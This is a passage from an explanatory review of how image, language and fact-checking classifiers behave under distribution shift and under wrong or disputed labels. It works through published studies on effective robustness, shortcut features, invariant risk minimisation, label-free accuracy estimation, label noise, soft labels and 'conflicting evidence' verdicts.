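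The method stopped working in very bad conditions. "Mild" meant that the models' average accuracy was at least 40%. For prints in the "extreme" group, where average accuracy was below 20%, the same chance was only 51%. Models misclassify most images under such conditions, and the synthetic tests could not predict which few they would still classify correctly. Wei and colleagues also limit their results to the images, models and cameras they studied. New places and populations bring changes that no list of corruptions includes. Researchers study those changes with naturally shifted test sets and with effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score would predict ("Do test scores predict performance in new real-world conditions?").

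## Do test scores predict performance in new real-world conditions?

Researchers test a classifier under natural distribution shift by collecting unaltered data from another place, period or source and comparing its accuracy on that data and on the ordinary test set. The corruptions in the previous section, such as added noise or blur, produce synthetic shifts.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts mostly did not carry over to natural ones. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set built by closely repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Models that held up unusually well under synthetic corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, did only slightly better than expected on ImageNetV2 (correlation 0.24).

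Training on larger and more varied data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.2 points lower than predicted, so more data alone was not enough. These networks are now old, but researchers still use the method Taori and colleagues applied to separate robustness from general accuracy.

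### Effective robustness

Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points and A loses only five. Taori and colleagues use this pair to show why neither the shifted accuracy nor the drop is a satisfactory measure of robustness. Their solution is a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy that models with standard training usually reach when their ordinary accuracy is x. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that baseline:

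ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

They estimate β by fitting a straight line to the standard models, after converting both accuracies to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is larger than a rise from 50% to 55%.

Suppose the fitted line in this example lowers the log-odds of accuracy by 0.8 at every level. A standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy would then reach 64% on the shifted data, and one with 90% would reach 80%. Model A has an effective robustness of +11 points and model B has −4, but B is still the better choice for use on the shifted data.

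An intervention can therefore raise effective robustness and still make a classifier less accurate on shifted data. Adversarial training did this on a set of video frames used to test whether a model stayed correct across nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they require a useful intervention to improve both measures.

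### Accuracy on the line

The baseline is useful only because standard models lie so close to it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data like its training set, using a scale similar to log-odds. For 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of a well-known set of small images, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it accounted for 98.4%. Training a model for longer, enlarging it or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

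Older theory gave no reason to expect such regularity. It only bounds how far a model's accuracy can move, by a distance d between the old distribution D and the new one D′:

| accuracy on D − accuracy on D′ | ≤ d(D, D′)

With a distance of 0.3, models that all score 90% on D could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on D′. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simple Gaussian model of the data, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance (how features vary together).

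If models' accuracy in new conditions rises in a straight line with their ordinary test scores, that is a good reason to choose the model with the best ordinary score. The slope and height of the line differ between shifts in conditions, so predicting that model's accuracy at a new site requires labelled examples from the site to fit the line.

### Where the line breaks

The satellite images come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arose in real applications. Another WILDS task, Camelyon17, doesn't follow the pattern. The task is to detect tumour in images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that isn't in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on the new one.

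Neither averaging each type of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of its training pictures, only reduced it. For a hospital choosing among these models, their ordinary scores would have been almost no guide to how they would perform on its own slides.

Accuracy under shift can also fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the models with the highest ordinary accuracy were not the best under shift, and further gains in ordinary accuracy eventually reduced shifted accuracy (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). Many studies use ordinary accuracy to decide which models to keep, which on such data discards the best models for the new conditions.

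Averaging can also obscure an inverse relation. Suppose a shifted test set has 800 pictures of a familiar kind and 200 of an awkward kind. One model gets 80% of the familiar pictures and 50% of the awkward ones right, for 74% overall. A second model gets 90% and 30%, for 78% overall, so its total is four points higher even though its accuracy on the awkward pictures is 20 points lower.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search standard shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary data tend to have lower accuracy. It found such groups across widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted test set. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026),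 Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the size of these groups at 6% to 75% of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

A search for examples that good models get wrong will find some even in random noise, so the result is convincing only if the examples have something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their examples are semantically coherent, and according to Jarvis, they separated out those that were merely difficult to classify. A doctor would recognise the pleural cases as a group. However, the 75% figure comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it is not a suitable estimate for an arbitrary new hospital.

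### Shortcut features

The usual explanation for these reversals is that the models have learned shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no dependable connection with it. If one hospital's X-rays carry a marking that happens to appear with a certain disease, a model can learn to use the marking to predict the disease. It will then do well on tests from that hospital but may miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. A stronger model may make fuller use of the marking, which raises its score at the first hospital and lowers it elsewhere.

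General-purpose models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 of these shortcuts from questions about real pictures. For instance, a model can answer that it is raining when the picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine. None of the 15 vision-language models tested scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would score 40.7%. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

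The scores are low partly because the researchers chose only questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had originally answered wrongly. The models tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations old. The attempted remedies are more informative. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated pictures raised a small Qwen model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of shortcut it had not trained on. It then did about 14% worse overall, so some of its ordinary accuracy had depended on the shortcuts.

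### Training a model to ignore the cue

A classifier may use an actor's name as a shortcut for judging whether a reviewer liked a film. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created this shortcut by inserting names into 5% of training reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in favourable ones and Adam Sandler mostly in unfavourable ones. They divided the reviews into two sets, called environments. The name always matched the verdict in one set and matched it 85% of the time in the other.

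Standard training pools the two sets and minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps them apart and looks for a classifier that is optimal in both at once. The practical version minimises

Σ over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ stands for the model's raw scores and w is a dummy multiplier. The slope is zero only if scaling all the scores up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment. A name that is always right deserves more weight than one that is right 85% of the time, so no single weight on the name suits both sets. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards words that are equally informative in both, and λ sets how hard it pushes.

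Grunenwald and colleagues then tested each review in three forms. The table gives the share of right answers, with λ at 100.

| Form of the test review | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no name inserted | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Name agrees with the verdict | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 0.574 | 0.671 |

IRM cut the accuracy gap between reviews with helpful names and those with misleading ones from about 30 points to under six. But it was less accurate than standard training on the original reviews, and it lost more accuracy with helpful names than it gained with misleading ones. If every review carried a name, IRM would be more accurate overall only if the name misled in more than about 60% of them. It is therefore useful when a change of setting has reversed the cue, but not when the cue usually still works. A milder penalty, with λ at 10, roughly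 matched standard training in overall accuracy (0.745 against 0.739) but only slightly reduced the dependence on names.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks far better when a shortcut reverses completely. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart from short biographies, using data in which gender strongly indicated the profession, and then reversed that link in the test data. Standard training averaged 43% over ten pairs, and IRM averaged 79%. They built the training environments so that the shortcut's strength differed between them. IRM needs this difference because its penalty can't detect a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment.

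Real data are seldom divided so conveniently, which may explain why specialised methods have done less well in broader comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training algorithms on seven datasets that each combine several sources, and found that carefully run standard training performed as well as the best of the methods designed for unfamiliar data. The newer results on reviews and biographies also come from a restricted set-up, in which the language model stayed fixed and only a final linear layer was trained. They support using IRM against a suspected cue whose strength varies in the training data, but not as general protection against new conditions.

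### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site are expensive, so several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy there from unlabelled inputs. If the model is 90% accurate on the old data, average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers on that data exceed. If only 70% of answers exceed that level at the new site, ATC predicts 70% accuracy. Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the mix of classes the model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the old data.

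Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models to see whether each method could rank the models correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the true one, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

| Shifted test set | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Mean of ten methods |
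|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.746 |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated data collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.565 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.328 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 0.185 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women only | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.248 |

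The means understate how well most methods work on corrupted pictures because one of the ten produces a score that falls as accuracy rises. That method had a correlation of −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C, while the other nine averaged 0.92. The low means in the bottom rows are not due to a single method. On CheXpert chest X-rays, five of the ten methods had correlations below −0.5, so a hospital that relied on one of those five would have tended to choose the worse models.

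Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts. In the CelebA photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women, so a model learns to use sex as evidence of hair colour. Shown a blond man, it answers "not blond" with high confidence. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will then favour the models that depend most on the shortcut. (The section "Can a classifier tell when its evidence is too poor to decide?" returns to confidence under shift.)

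To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to single categories of pictures in another dataset, where the groups were narrow but had no strong shortcut. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that a narrow test group is not enough to cause the failure. Large visible changes don't always cause it either. On NICO++, which moves objects to new backgrounds such as grass, rock or water, nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7. Methods that don't use labels seem to work when the inputs look different but still mean the same thing, and to fail when a cue the model relies on is no longer reliable. Labels are needed to tell which of these has happened.

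### When the users change

A language model also meets new conditions when different people start to use it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using English prompts that real users had sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their framework, LENS, contains 192 pairings of training and test data that differ by time, type of user or location. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, and judged which were better.

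The models trained on other groups' prompts lost 73% of these contests on average. An answer can lose and still be good, so this does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The results also varied widely. When the data differed only in time, the models lost 44% of contests and won 37%, a modest disadvantage that tended to grow with the delay. Across types of user they lost about 87% and won 2%, and across locations they lost 88% and won 1%.

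Losses were twice as large between types of user as between time periods, even though prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike. Their similarity score was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.96 for random samples, so the amount of shift does not explain the larger losses. The cause remains unclear, but part of it may be that the rival's training data in the time comparisons also covered the earlier months, which would make the two models similar. Better prompts or answers in some groups cannot explain the lopsided results, because every group served as both training data and test data for every other. The contests involved open-ended answers, so they do not measure how much accuracy a language model would lose when choosing among fixed classes.

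### New tissue and new stains

Pathology provides a closer test of classification, using much newer models than those in which Miller and colleagues first saw the Camelyon17 spread. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) evaluated 12 pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images for a range of later uses. They kept each network fixed and used four datasets to train simple classifiers on its output, mostly to separate tumour from healthy tissue.

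Yajnik and colleagues grouped images by similarity and held out entire groups for testing, to imitate a move to unfamiliar tissue. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The average drop in AUC, compared with an ordinary random split of the same data, ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across datasets. They link the largest drop to images from the same patients and slides appearing in both the training and test data for that dataset. Some of that drop therefore reflects an ordinary score that was too high.

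The better foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some older or smaller networks lost as much as 0.36. Larger size helped only up to roughly 600 million parameters. Beyond that, accuracy on dissimilar tissue tended to stay flat or fall slightly, and models with more than a billion parameters had no advantage. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the variety and quality of the training data now matter more than size, which agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for photographs in 2020.

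They also altered the images in 11 ways. Blur, rotation and cropping did the least harm, stain changes did more, and noise, brightness and compression did the most, with average AUCs of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Random noise would be unlikely to push an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, but the software searched, within set limits, for the version of each alteration that hurt the model most. A laboratory with ordinary variation in its stains should therefore expect smaller losses.

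### Plausible scenes, chosen for difficulty

The same caution applies to one of the largest recent drops in accuracy. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, report that image classifiers' accuracy fell by about 45% on automatically generated scenes. Their method begins with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, which may add another object or change the dragonfly's appearance or the setting. A filter discards captions that are improbable as language, an image generator makes pictures from the rest, and an object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.

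An older network, ResNet-50, then classifies the remaining pictures, and the method keeps the one that gives the network the highest loss. The edit that produced this picture stays in the caption for the next round. After three rounds, the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The caption is good English, but it describes a scene that few real photographs would show.

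Keeping only the hardest picture inflates the measured loss in accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a 20% chance of getting each plausible scene wrong, independently of the others. If a tester repeatedly draws ten scenes and keeps one the classifier gets wrong whenever there is one, the classifier will fail on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the scenes kept. The effect is weaker when one network selects the pictures and others are tested on them, as here, but it remains because networks share weaknesses. When six selecting networks all chose the same picture with a hot-air balloon as the hardest, three models not used in the selection scored 11.9 points lower on it than on the alternatives.

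Choosing test images that one network misclassified can also distort comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues observed this on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A, so the usual linear relationship between the two scores bent sharply at ResNet-50.

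Wrong labels probably add to the loss on the generated scenes. Sivakumar and colleagues asked people to check 699 pictures and found that 79 of those the detector accepted, about one in six, did not contain the object. A classifier can't be expected to name an object that isn't there, so these pictures tend to produce a high loss. Because the method selects for high loss, mislabeled pictures may make up more than one in six of the final test sets.

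Some of the effect is real. Unedited generated pictures lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the artificial look of the images does not explain it. Networks trained adversarially or against distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones. The scenes are useful for finding combinations that confuse a classifier, such as an animal beside a balloon. To estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, a tester would have to sample scenes at random, in the proportions in which they occur, and check the labels by hand.

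### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these studies followed a classifier in daily use, where staff and equipment also affect the evidence it receives. A well-known medical case is a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Researchers studied it in working clinics, and Taori and colleagues quote the lesson that "an accuracy assessment from a lab goes only so far".

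A test set that contains only usable photographs doesn't measure how often a system will have to reject one. Suppose a screening system is right on 95% of the photographs it accepts, both in the laboratory and in the clinic, but rejects one clinic photograph in five as too dark or blurred. Only 76% of the clinic's patients then get a correct answer from the system, and the overall result also depends on what happens to the patients it turned away. A report that gives accuracy on accepted photographs without coverage, the share of photographs accepted, would show no change between the laboratory and the clinic.

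The most direct safeguard is to label a sample of local cases before relying on the system. With 400 randomly chosen cases and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a drop as large as those on Camelyon17. The margin is much wider for small groups. If 20 of the 400 patients have a pleural condition, the margin for them is about 17 points, and a serious failure could go unnoticed. A hospital that suspects the system does badly on one kind of case has to collect extra cases of that kind, and it needs doctors who can agree on the diagnosis for each one.

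## What if the labels are wrong or people disagree about the right answer?

The accuracy figures so far mostly measure how often a classifier matches the recorded label, which may not be the right answer. A clerk may enter "healthy" for a scan that the radiologist called diseased. A scan may be too blurred for anyone to read, but someone still has to enter a diagnosis on the form. Or two experienced radiologists may read a perfectly sharp scan differently.

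If a clerk enters the wrong label for a scan, someone can correct it by checking the radiologist's report. A blurred scan needs replacing, because asking more people to read it only adds guesses. Until a new scan arrives, its label should be "unreadable". When competent readers disagree about a clear scan, the record should keep both readings, because deleting one would make the answer look more certain than it is.

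The label alone doesn't show which of these has happened, but having several people relabel the case helps. If they agree with each other but not with the original label, that label is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, better evidence may settle the question, which would suggest that the input was at fault. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had two more annotators relabel 50 factual claims using the passage the original label was based on, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. Agreement would probably have been lower if each annotator had searched for evidence separately.

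Annotators' reasons can also help to distinguish mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each label and later judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate alternative if the other annotators accept it after reading the explanation.

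### Wrong labels in training

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels. In the most severe condition, there was one wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes, for every correct one. They trained for longer so that the network still saw as many correct examples as before. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

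| Dataset | Classes | Clean training labels | Half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.30% | 85.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.96% | 61.65% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 62.30% | 50.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 64.52% | 45.92% |
| ImageNet-1000 | 1,000 | 73.78% | 74.78% |

Peng and Jin attribute the last result to the amount of correct information in ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Correct examples tend to shift the network's weights in similar directions, while random errors shift them in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Peng and Jin measured the similarity of these directions in a small language model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It averaged 0.52 between correct examples and 0.001 between corrupted ones.

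The slight improvement on ImageNet-1000 probably comes from the longer training, as Peng and Jin say. When they kept the amount of training fixed, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1%, which is still impressive with half the labels wrong.

The table is weaker evidence that the amount of clean data is the cause. ImageNet-100 has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet-10, yet noisy labels did more harm there. The training settings also differed between the clean and noisy runs. On ImageNet-100, the noisy run used batches four times as large and half as many passes through the data, so it made an eighth as many weight updates. On ImageNet-1000, the noisy run used the same batch size and twice as many passes, so it made twice as many updates. These settings, rather than the labels, may explain some of the contrast between ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-1000.

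Random errors are also the least harmful kind. Peng and Jin repeated the CIFAR experiments with systematic errors, in which every wrong label was the class listed after the correct one. With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 94.17% to 40.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.54% to 33.39% on CIFAR-100. With a third of the labels wrong, however, the CIFAR-10 network scored 87.99%, close to the 89.19% it reached with random errors.

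A classifier answers with the most probable class, so the effect of wrong labels depends on how they are spread across the classes. If half of the labels on cat pictures are wrong at random, "cat" still has 50% of the labels and each of the nine other classes has under 6%. If every wrong label is "deer", then "cat" and "deer" are tied. A network that recognised pictures as well as the one trained on clean labels, but chose between the tied labels at random, would score about 47%, not far above the 40.72% observed.

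Peng and Jin also propose a formula for the share of label information that errors destroy. With ten classes and half the labels wrong, random errors destroy 78% of it. Applying the same formula to errors that lean one way gives only 30%, although they did far more damage. The amount of surviving information is therefore a poor guide to the damage here. It matters more whether the right class is still the most common label for each kind of input.

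This limits what the ImageNet result implies for other tasks. When there are only two classes, such as "true" and "false", every random error turns a label into the other class, so labels that are half wrong contain no information. Errors can also concentrate in one kind of case. If annotators mislabel 60% of a kind that makes up 8% of the data, under 5% of all labels are wrong, but a classifier will tend to learn the wrong answer for that kind. More labels from the same annotators would repeat the mistake, so someone else should check a sample of each kind.

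### Wrong labels in tests

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measurement instead of the model. Suppose a test has two classes, a share e of its labels is wrong at random, and a model is truly right with probability a. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is right 97% of the time scores 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or 92.3%. Random errors multiply every gap between models by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the true gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.7, but the better model still scores higher.

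Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two models if one shares the annotators' mistakes. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, while a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators scores 100%. Any score above 95% means that the model is reproducing some of the wrong labels, and a model that scores 97% must match at least two-fifths of them.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had people check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average across the test sets. Removing or correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models, as the formula would predict for random errors.

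Even a few wrong labels can account for most of a good model's apparent errors. The model above that is right 97% of the time disagrees with 7.7% of the labels, and in 63% of those disagreements the label is wrong. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the label is wrong in only 17% of disagreements. As models improve, people who inspect their apparent errors should expect a larger share to be faulty labels.

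In *DeepFact* (2026), experts re-examined 30 claims on which an AI verifier disagreed with the labels in a fact-checking dataset. They sided with the verifier on 28 of them, without knowing which verdict came from the verifier and which from the dataset. However, they were allowed to use language models, which may have biased them towards the AI's answer.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models sort 40 apparent errors from four datasets. Both models marked 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The two agreed on only 72% of the errors, so the 38% figure is rough. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that label noise alone could explain differences between systems of less than about five points.

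The researchers looked only at cases where a model and a label disagreed, so these percentages are not error rates for whole datasets. Correcting a test set this way also favours the model that flagged the cases, because researchers recheck the labels it disagrees with but leave in place any wrong labels it matches. A fair clean-up would also relabel a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree.

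### Learning from the spread of answers

Relabelling cannot fix a question when people really disagree about the answer. In one item from the LeWiDi-2025 competition on learning with disagreements, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. No rating has a majority, and the average of 1.25 is more than two points from every rating.

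The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of people who gave each answer. Suppose 60% of annotators call a reply ironic. Training on the majority vote tells the classifier that "ironic" is simply correct, and so pushes its probability towards 100%. Training on the soft label usually means minimising the cross-entropy

−Σ over c of q(c) log p(c)

where q(c) is the share of people who chose class c and p(c) is the model's probability for it. The minimum is at p = q, so the model learns to report 60%.

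Cross-entropy is less convenient for comparing items, because a perfect prediction scores 0 when annotators are unanimous but 0.67 when they split 60 to 40. LeWiDi-2025 replaced it with distances that are always 0 for a perfect prediction. For categories, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, Σ |p(c) − q(c)|. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of misplaced probability by how far it would have to move. If everyone answers 5, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of 4 and 10 for a prediction of −5, whereas the Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

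The Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence when there are few annotators. If 90% of the population would call a reply ironic, all five annotators on a panel will call it ironic 59% of the time. A system that predicts 100% then gets a lower, and therefore better, average score (0.20) than one that predicts the true 90% (0.24). Cross-entropy doesn't have this weakness.

The competition's second task was to predict each annotator's answers. The table shows the errors on this task, where 0 is perfect. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong labels, and for the two rating scales it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

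| Judgment | Annotators | Always the most frequent answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (scale) | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Same meaning (scale) | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The systems did well when the same four people had labelled everything. But the leading systems also used those people's written explanations for their labels, which would not exist for a new case. The irony task comes closest to real use because it has hundreds of annotators and nine languages. There, the best system cut the error by less than three percentage points. When it predicted the share of people who would see irony, it was off by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for a fixed guess.

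Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

The three leading systems predicted each annotator's answer, then pooled the answers into soft labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The overall winner, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also used such examples. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these examples greatly improved the winner's results, while annotators' age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. However, another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity helpful.

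### When the right verdict is "conflicting evidence"

Annotators can also agree that the evidence points both ways. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, therefore added the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". One claim with this verdict is that the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018, according to an early estimate.

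Automated fact-checkers have done very badly on such claims. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reported near-zero scores on them, and a detector trained specifically to find them also failed. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 0.06 and an average of 0.02, under scoring that counted a verdict only if the system had also found adequate evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which covers a successor task for claims with pictures, reported 0.29 for the winner and 0 for every other system.

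These scores are based on very few claims. Only 17 of the 1,000 claims in the 2025 test were conflicting, so a score of 0.06 is one success. In the picture test, seven of the 352 claims were conflicting, and the winner got two right. The results show that the systems were poor at this verdict, but can't show which was best.

The scoring also gives developers little reason to improve. A system that never answers "conflicting" loses at most 1.7 points on the 2025 test, and Akhtar and colleagues report that some teams dropped the rare verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checker scored 65% on 100 AVeriTeC claims, while answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%. Averaging the per-class accuracies separates the two, giving the fact-checker 57.6% and the constant answer 25%.

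Part of the problem is finding both sides of the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) removed that difficulty by giving language models the annotated evidence for 150 conflicting claims. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the models not to pick a side in such cases and included three examples. Four models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. These error rates are far lower than in the competitions, but still high for a task with such explicit instructions.

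Some of those failures may be disputes about the label. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A competent fact-checker could defend labeling the claim "refuted". Xu notes that nobody has established how reliably people assign the "conflicting" label in AVeriTeC.

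Label disputes probably don't explain most of the failures, though. When Xu asked two of the models afresh whether the evidence was materially two-sided, they said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. They said so for under 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. ("What do language models do when their sources disagree?" covers how models choose between contradictory documents.)

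The label also combines two judgments. Usmanova and colleagues point out that evidence can be contradictory, or a claim can use evidence selectively. The emissions claim could be called cherry-picking even though none of its figures contradict each other. Separate labels would make it clearer what a system had missed.

The 2025 test excludes claims on which people kept disagreeing. Two annotators had to reach the same verdict on each claim. If they differed, the claim went to a second round, and the organisers discarded it if the verdicts differed again. The test therefore includes claims whose evidence people agreed was conflicting, but not the most contested ones, where a fact-checker's confidence matters a great deal.

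### Majority labels or the full record

The case for majority labels is strongest when each item has one correct answer. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. A soft label would count each mistake as a legitimate opinion. Majority labels also suit decisions that allow only one outcome, such as whether to remove a post, and they make accuracy simple to compute.

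On questions where people really disagree, the majority answer from a small panel depends partly on luck. If the population splits 60 to 40, a panel of three will choose the minority answer 35% of the time, and the dataset will record it as the truth. A classifier trained on such labels doesn't learn that the question is open, so its output can't alert users to the disagreement. A soft label from three people is also a crude estimate, but averaged over many similar cases, such labels train the classifier to output roughly the right probability.

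Storing every individual label is better than storing only the majority label, because nobody can recover the minority answers from it. Anyone who needs the majority can compute it later. People can still correct labeling mistakes, and a platform can act on the most common answer while sending evenly split cases to a human reviewer.

The main objection to collecting many labels for every case is cost. Checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, so asking ten people about each of several thousand claims would be expensive. Getting two labels for each case and adding more only when they differ would be cheaper, but it would miss about half of the cases that split the population 60 to 40, because two people agree on such a case 52% of the time. Collecting many labels for a small random sample would show how common these cases are.

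## Can a classifier tell when its evidence is too poor to decide?

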